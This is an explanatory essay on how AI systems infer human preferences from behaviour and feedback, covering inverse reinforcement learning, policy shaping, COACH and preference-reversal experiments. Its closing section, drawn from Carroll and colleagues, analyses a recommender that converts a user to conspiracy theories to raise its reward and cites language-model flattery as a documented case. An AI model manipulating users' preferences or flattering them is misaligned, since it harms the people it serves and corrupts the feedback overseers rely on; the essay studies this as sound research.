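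Any program that produces a planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour can, with almost no extra code, produce the behaviour itself by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines can then describe the person as acting this way whatever the rewards are, and set every reward to zero. A different short addition gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, so that every habit and mistake counts as exactly what they wanted. Neither of these programs can be much longer than the shortest one that fits the behaviour.

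A realistic explanation probably needs a much longer program. For example, in experiments, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and individuals change their minds about it. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture. If it is wrong, a preference for simplicity might still rule out some of the contrived explanations.

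Another problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, any explanation turns into its opposite, but the behaviour stays the same. The programs for the two explanations are almost the same length, and which is slightly shorter may depend on the programming language. Simplicity is therefore not a reliable reason to think that people want what they pursue rather than the opposite.

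### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One approach that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, then adjusts this model to fit their systematic errors.

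In the commuter's case, the designer could assume that moving to a new city weakens habits but doesn't change preferences. If the commuter starts cycling after moving, the system can attribute the earlier driving to habit. Without that assumption, it would be just as possible that the commuter's preferences had changed.

Evidence about how people reach their decisions could help too. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want to win money, having worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Someone who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell them apart, but only if they knew what each step referred to, which is hard to establish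 for a human brain.

A simpler option is to ask Alice. Lyngs and colleagues say this hands responsibility for the assumptions back to the user, but that what people say they want depends on how and when someone asks. They see no obvious way to decide whether to use the latest answer or an average over the last week or year. An answer is also a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. "I'd rather cycle" might be a sincere preference or what the person thinks they ought to say. The advantage of asking is that the designer knows exactly what the person was responding to and can study how people respond to such questions.

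### Taking account of the available responses

Jeon and colleagues' method, reward-rational choice, makes use of this knowledge. It treats each response as a choice from the set of responses the person could have given, C:

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ over every c′ in C of exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the reward function and ψ(c) is the behaviour that response c stands for. In a comparison, C contains the two options and each stands for itself. Spoken instructions need more interpretation. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this because C includes the other instructions the person could have given.

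The set of available responses can completely change the meaning of a response. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to a goal. Crossing the rug costs the person 5 and going around it costs 1. The robot knows this, but thinks it equally likely that reaching the goal is worth 3 or only 0.5. The person presses the stop button. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | Goal is worth 3 | Goal is worth 0.5 |
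|---|---|---|
| Value of letting the robot continue | −2 | −4.5 |
| Value of stopping it | 0 | 0 |
| Value of steering it around the rug | 2 | −0.5 |
| Probability of stopping it, if steering is impossible | 88% | 99% |
| Probability of stopping it, if steering is possible | 12% | 62% |

If the person could only stop the robot or let it continue, the robot learns almost nothing about the goal, and the probability that the goal is worth only 0.5 rises from 50% to just 53%. If the person could also have steered the robot, that probability rises to 84%, because someone who cared about the goal would have steered.

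This correction can go wrong when the designer is mistaken about C. If the interface allowed steering but nobody had told the person, the robot would wrongly conclude that they hardly cared about the goal because they didn't steer.

Jeon and colleagues tested a related problem in simulations where a person could either stop a robot or correct its path near lava. The robot learned more when it took into account which kind of feedback the person had chosen not to give. But if the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, assuming that choice was informative made the robot's decisions considerably worse. They advise dropping the assumption if people seem bad at choosing the right kind of feedback.

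The formula also can't correct for an anchor, because it allows only for random mistakes. A designer could add a term for the starting position of a slider, but would first have to measure how strongly that position affects people's answers.

### Treating feedback as a label

Other corrections apply to the rewards and punishments that trainers give while watching an agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes TAMER, in which the agent maximises the feedback it predicts, from methods that use feedback to change the policy directly.

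Policy shaping is one of these methods. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each piece of feedback as a label that says whether an action was right or wrong. If a teacher's labels are correct with probability C, the probability that an action is good is

P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. (This C is unrelated to the set of responses above.) With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. Extra praise makes the agent more certain that the action is good, but it doesn't give the agent anything to collect, so a generous teacher can't create a positive circuit.

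The agent can also learn from points it earns in its environment. It estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best, multiplies this by the probability based on the labels, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose the agent can go left or right. If its experience gives left a 60% chance of being best and the labels give right an 80% chance, it goes right 73% of the time.

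Griffith and colleagues compared policy shaping with adding the feedback to the game's points, using small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger and a computer program as the teacher. On a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher and 1 is the highest possible score, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when the feedback was constant and correct. Adding the feedback to the points scored 0.54 and 0.11, and in Frogger it could trap the agent in endless loops. But when the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping scored slightly lower than the other method in Pac-Man.

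The designer has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent almost ignore the teacher. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky because the agent then treats a single label as certain, so one mistaken label can rule out the best action.

### Human teachers and the meaning of silence

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people. They all labelled the same recorded moves on two boards, first with no instructions about what silence meant. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. The table shows the average scores of agents trained with the labels:

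| Source of the labels | One board | Other board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence meant approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence meant criticism | 459 | 410 |

The people did better than the simulated teacher, probably because the simulation accounted for only one way of winning and criticised moves that led to others. But one change in the instructions removed most or all of the people's advantage, even though they were judging the same moves.

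How the system interprets silence also matters, because people gave no feedback about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when people had been told that silence meant criticism. This may not be true of teachers in general. The recorded moves were better than random, so even approving every move worked better than criticising every move. If the player had been worse, treating silence as criticism might have worked better.

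The formula also treats each label as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. With C = 0.8, if someone makes the same mistake three times, the formula gives a 98% probability that a bad move is good.

Designers can sometimes change the interface to make their assumptions more accurate. Cederborg and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, who gave trainers a separate button for encouragement. The trainers then used the reward button less to encourage the agents, and the agents learned better.

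### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that a trainer's feedback on an action depends on how the agent has been behaving, although policy shaping and TAMER both assume it doesn't.

They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. For the first two rounds, the dog was either bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it avoided them but took a detour) or good (it took the best route). In the third round, every dog took the detour. People gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Their average feedback for the first step of the detour was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

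People rewarded a step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it wasn't. The averages for the alright and good dogs did not differ significantly. This result is about a single step, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each action has a fixed label. Jeon and colleagues' formula can account for it if a punishment is taken to mean that the person expected something better.

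MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is close to the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Q^π is the agent's expected return if it takes action a and then carries on as usual, and V^π is its expected return if it just carries on as usual. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage (Q^π − V^π) of about 3, so the trainer praises it. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −3, so the trainer punishes it. The best action's advantage is then close to 0, so the trainer can stop rewarding it.

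Their algorithm, COACH, changes the policy after each piece of feedback f:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. If feedback equals the advantage on average, the algorithm reaches a policy that no small change can improve. This remains true if the trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state, for example as general encouragement.

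MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose a new action every 33 milliseconds from blurry camera data. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that required combining skills.

TAMER also forgot things it had learned. In one test, the trainer used a rapid series of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. It then drove forward. TAMER predicts how much reward an action will get, and because the single reward was smaller than the earlier series, TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still. With COACH, any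 reward makes the robot more likely to repeat the action.

The robot tests are weaker evidence than the dog experiment because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used teaching strategies that COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

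Each kind of feedback has its own weaknesses, so a system might do better by collecting several kinds. For example, Najar and Chetouani distinguish evaluating an action from correcting it. An agent with four possible actions learns from a punishment only that one of them was wrong, but it learns from a correction which one was right.

Jeon and colleagues' formula gives a simple way to combine feedback, by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses:

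P(all responses | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × …

In simulations, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function fastest at first, and comparisons were better for refining it later. Using both gave more accurate results than demonstrations alone.

The multiplication is valid only if the responses are independent once r is known. That assumption is reasonable when the system decides which kind of feedback to request, but not when people choose for themselves, because their choice is also informative. The assumption also fails when one misunderstanding affects several kinds of feedback.

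In the flats example, the true weight on cost is 0.5, and the system picks the wrong flat if its estimate is above 0.556. Suppose a slider gives an estimate of 0.6 and comparisons give 0.44. The average is 0.52, so the system picks the right flat. If the comparisons also overestimate the weight on cost and give 0.56, the average is 0.58. The system then picks the wrong flat, and is more confident because the two methods nearly agree.

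Even opposite biases may not cancel out. If the system has 25 slider answers and 5 comparisons, and each answer is equally noisy, it will give the slider five times as much weight as the comparisons. The estimate is then about 0.57, and the system picks the wrong flat again. Standard methods give more weight to answers with less random error, even if those answers are more biased.

Changing the format is therefore most useful when errors in the new format have a different cause. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means "informative" will probably apply that meaning in ratings, comparisons and written corrections. Demonstrations and comparisons differ more in their problems, since a person may be unable to perform a task well but still recognise good performance. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* learned from both, but the study compared ways of choosing questions, so it doesn't show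 how much using both kinds of feedback helped.

### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

All these methods replace a simple assumption about people with a more detailed one, which can also be wrong.

| Method | What the designer has to know | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | What options people had, and how their wishes led to their actions | The system treats habits and errors as preferences |
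| Reward-rational choice | Which responses people considered, and what they meant by each | The system reads meaning into options that people never considered |
| Policy shaping | How often labels are right, and what silence means | The system trusts a repeated mistake or ignores good advice |
| COACH | That people judge actions against the agent's current behaviour | The agent may settle for actions that are only acceptable |
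| Combined feedback | Which errors the formats share | The system becomes more confident in a shared error |

COACH can't learn which acceptable action is best if a trainer praises them all equally. In the example with returns of 2, 5 and 8, a trainer might give +1 for either of the two better actions and −1 for the worst. The agent would learn to avoid the worst action but would have no reason to prefer the action that returns 8 to the one that returns 5. Some people in Ho and colleagues' garden experiment gave feedback like this, rewarding almost any move onto the path.

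Policy shaping has the opposite difficulty. If a trainer praises a detour five times because it is an improvement, and later starts punishing it, the agent needs five punishments to return to neutral. The trainer also needs to know a nearly optimal policy, according to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020). A COACH trainer only needs to recognise improvements, but has to keep track of how the agent currently behaves.

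For live training, the evidence favours both COACH and policy shaping over treating feedback as reward to accumulate. The choice between them depends on how the trainers give feedback. A designer can test this in advance by showing trainers the same action from an agent that usually does worse and from one that usually does better. COACH is the better match if the feedback changes sign, as it did with the virtual dogs, and policy shaping is better if the feedback stays the same.

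IRL is harder to test in this way because nobody assigned people's goals in their everyday behaviour. It is probably safest to use for tasks that people do well and with few constraints, since their actions then closely reflect what they want. For other tasks, Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

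## Is there a preference before the question is asked?

People sometimes have only a partial preference before they are asked. Most people would rather have more money than less, however the question is put. But when two options are close in value and good in different ways, many people rank them one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when putting a price on each.

The idea of elicitation bias depends on people having a latent preference, u, before they are asked. If they work out u while answering, the question may have no existing preference to distort.

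### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

| | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The students first picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a settled ranking should set a higher price on the bet they picked.

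The students picked the P bet about half the time but put a higher price on the $ bet 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 (73%) later asked more for the $ bet every time they had picked the P bet.

Careless answers can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which everyone has one true ranking and makes random slips, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability that someone truly prefers the P bet, fitting the data would require p(1 − p) to be about 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. In the experiment, people picked the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. They weren't indifferent either, since those who picked the P bet reported preferring it just as strongly when they later priced the $ bet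 higher as when they didn't.

No money was at stake, so the researchers ran a stricter version with 14 students who played the bets for real. The students saw each pair three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last answer counted. To encourage honest prices, the researchers used a roulette wheel to generate an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise played it. The student's price affected only whether the bet was sold, not how much the student received, so the best strategy was to name exactly what the bet was worth to them. Six students still reversed every time they had picked the P bet, and another five did so sometimes.

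The researchers then tried to talk these 11 students out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after hearing how someone could exploit them. Suppose a person values the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4, but would rather play the P bet. An experimenter who owns both can sell them the $ bet for $6, swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for $4. The experimenter now has both bets again and $2 of the person's money, and can start over. The last two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. Another participant said that the value of the $ bet had changed when it "wasn't being compared with something".

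In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino and found the same pattern among gamblers. Slovic reports that for one pair of bets, each with an expected value of nine chips, 87% of the people who picked the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result as it applied to economics. They listed 13 objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Slovic recounts that they added special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people were inflating their prices as if bargaining, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, people kept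 reversing their preferences. Another sceptic, Reilly, put the cash on the desk in front of each participant and raised the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less common but far from rare.

### How the response changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. This is anchoring, but the anchor comes from the bet, not from an analyst. A choice between two bets has no such starting point.

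A larger experiment with 49 pairs supported this. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when the $ bet had the smaller one, but the size of the losses didn't affect which bet they priced higher. The size of the winnings affected the prices but not the choices.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic offered a more general explanation in 1988, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They proposed that the weights people give to attributes depend on the kind of response they have to make. In the notation of the flats example, the single weight w becomes a separate weight for each response mode m:

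value = w_m × (score on one attribute) + (1 − w_m) × (score on the other)

In the road-safety experiment, for example, people's choices and their matching answers favoured different programmes. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* later extended the finding to other types of response. Judgements of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices, cash values resembled matching answers, and ratings fell in between. A designer who switches from comparisons to ratings may therefore also change how much weight people give each attribute.

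When people price a bet, they give more weight to the money it could pay because the price is also in money. Slovic describes two tests of this idea. The rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week of free films or a dinner for two instead of money. Reversals also appeared without gambling when people considered $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher cash value on the later one 75% of the time.

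Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that changing weights did not fit their data, and argued instead that the form of the question changes how people combine the information. Under some conditions, people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness looked like a sum of probability and utility, and their prices looked like a product. Suppose one bet scores 0.9 on probability and 0.2 on utility, and another scores 0.3 and 0.7. The sums are 1.1 and 1.0, so the safer bet gets the higher rating. The products are 0.18 and 0.21, so the riskier bet gets the higher price.

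In Mellers and colleagues' account, the underlying values of 0.2 and 0.7 are the same in both tasks, and only the way people combine them changes. If so, a person could have stable feelings about each prize and each chance but no ranking of the bets until a question made them combine those feelings. A system could learn the feelings and still have no grounds for picking a bet.

### Do people build preferences or discover them?

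Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering. He quotes a joke that Tversky and Thaler used about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. Simon (2008) cites a similar comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like something built by an architect than something dug up by an archaeologist.

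The reversals support this view, but only for a limited range of decisions. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with nearly equal expected values, making one attractive for its odds (the P bet) and the other for its prize (the $ bet). If the P bet had paid $40 instead of $4, probably few people would have asked more for the $ bet. Answers also aren't arbitrary just because people construct them. The researchers predicted the direction of the reversals in advance, which they could do only because people construct their answers in regular ways.

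Plott came to a different view, the discovered preference hypothesis, which he set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He argued that people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect them. On this view, Lichtenstein and Slovic had observed people at the start of that process.

The best evidence for Plott's view comes from markets. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and non-market settings while varying incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic writes that this line of work and an earlier experiment by Chu and Chu eradicated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) make the weaker claim that Cox and Grether reduced how often reversals occur.

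Consistent answers after practice don't prove that people have discovered what they wanted. Someone who loses $2 every time their price and their choice disagree will learn to make them agree, by changing either one. People in a repeated market also see what others pay, and those prices can act as anchors, much as predicted ratings did for users of a film site. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden called this possibility the shaping hypothesis in 2003. An experimenter could tell discovery from shaping by starting groups with different prices or question forms and checking whether they all end up with the same ranking.

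Plott's view seems most plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they soon feel, such as what to have for lunch. Few of the systems in the earlier sections ask about such choices. A flat hunter moves once every few years, and an annotator who picks the worse of two chatbot answers suffers no consequences and usually never finds out. Plott's view is even harder to apply to moral choices, since Keswani and colleagues had to allow for people who change their minds partway through the questions.

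### Counting only the choices that hold in every frame

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, two economists, tried to judge what is good for a person without first settling whether preferences are built or found. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they work only with choices. They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and a frame, d, which is any feature of the situation that might affect the choice but shouldn't matter to the person's welfare, such as which option comes first. Their criterion is

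x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and whatever the frame

Suppose someone picks the P bet but prices the $ bet higher. If choosing and pricing count as two frames, the criterion ranks neither bet above the other. Now suppose there is a third bet with the same odds as the $ bet but a prize of $10 instead of $16. If the person never picks the $10 bet when the $ bet is available, the criterion ranks the $ bet above it. A system that follows the criterion can then rule out the $10 bet, but it can't decide between the other two.

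The resulting ranking can't be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, a person offered all three could never choose any of them, but people do choose something. So nobody can exploit the ranking the way the experimenters threatened to exploit their students.

The drawback of this safety is that the criterion often leaves options unranked. Each extra frame can only remove rankings, so a designer who tests ten wordings will usually reach fewer firm conclusions than one who tests two. Bernheim and Rangel allow the designer to discard some frames, such as when evidence shows that people misread the options. That helps, but someone has to decide what counts as a misreading, so Armstrong and Mindermann's point about normative assumptions applies here too.

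The criterion also leaves open what counts as a frame and what counts as part of the option, and people's choices alone can't settle this. In the ultimatum game, people rejected more unfair offers when they knew their answers would train an AI. If that knowledge is only a frame, the two groups' answers conflict and the criterion can't rank accepting against rejecting. But if the knowledge changes what people are choosing, the groups answered different questions and their answers don't conflict.

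### What "unbiased" can mean

These disagreements leave at least four things that a designer could mean by an unbiased method.

| Meaning | How to test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the decision with a known u | Outside experiments with assigned goals, nobody knows u |
| Convergence after experience | Let people practise with feedback, then ask again | Practice may teach consistency or shape the preference |
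| Agreement across question forms | Ask in several ways and keep what stays the same | Close options stay unranked, and all the forms may share a bias |
| Endorsement on reflection | Show people their conflicting answers and let them settle the matter | The explanation may push them one way |

Accuracy makes sense as a standard only if u exists before the question is asked. It is the right standard for Knox and Stone's robots and for the delivery game, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could influence people's answers without changing the value of any outcome. Plott's standard is convergence, and Bernheim and Rangel's is agreement across forms. If Slovic is right, there is no earlier answer, and endorsement is the most natural replacement for accuracy. A designer can still ask whether the person had the relevant facts, saw the options presented in more than one way and stands by the result.

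The four can disagree about the same person. Suppose a student chooses the P bet over the $ bet but asks a higher price for the $ bet. Agreement across forms gives no ranking, because these two answers conflict. After 50 rounds in a market, the student might rank the $ bet higher in both tasks. If someone instead just points out the conflict, the student might decide that the price was a mistake and keep the P bet.

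Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews are a small test of endorsement, and the results are not encouraging. The two students who refused to change had thought about both answers and endorsed both. The three who changed only after hearing about the money pump may have been avoiding embarrassment. The interviewers openly tried to get people to change and became more directive when people resisted, so the interviews involved persuasion as well as reflection. A neutral explanation would be better, but it would still be another question, whose wording and order could affect the answer.

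### When the system can change the person

In the cases so far, the question influenced the answer by accident. But a system that learns from people's reactions may also gain by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a reward function that depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same action can then get a different score.

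Their main example is Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he scores that step at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. From then on he scores each further step of the same content at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. Over n steps, a system that keeps showing him the content collects

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

which is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. They think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to it, and they put TAMER in the same group.

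Every answer Bob gives is sincere, and the system reads each one correctly. Asking him again wouldn't help, because the new Bob wants to carry on. He would probably also pass most of the tests in the table above: his answers are stable, they stay the same however the system words the question, and he endorses them. The objection to what happened comes from the earlier Bob, and none of those tests measures what he wanted.

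As with the robots that never reached the water, shortening the planning horizon helps up to a point. A system that plans only one step ahead leaves Bob alone. But it will also show people clickbait, which gets a good reaction now and erodes their trust later, because only a system that plans further ahead can account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible states of mind, a system maximising real-time reward will always influence the person if doing so raises the long-run average score and the system plans far enough ahead.

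They then compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulating Bob pays even in a single step |
| The person at the start | The system locks in early views, or pursues an ambition that makes the person miserable |
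| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop further, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The system produces clickbait and is less capable |
| One version of the person, picked as the right one | Someone has to pick it |
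| Every version, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there, which makes him unhappy at every step. So a system that respects what people said at the start can still change them for the worse.

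Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Suppose Bob's scores belonged to someone who hates exercise, reluctantly starts, and comes to love it. The math would be the same, but many people would want the system to go ahead.

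These are toy examples that assume the system knows exactly how each version of the person would score everything. They show that the objectives can fail, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues answer that the assumption strengthens their case, because the problem remains even when there is nothing left to learn about the person. They also cite flattery by language models and clickbait in recommenders as documented examples of the behaviour their analysis would predict.

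The most cautious of the eight objectives closely resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, with versions of a person in place of frames. Both allow a change only when no frame or version counts against it, and both often provide no guidance when frames or versions conflict. For Bob, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies every version of him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in cases like this, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.
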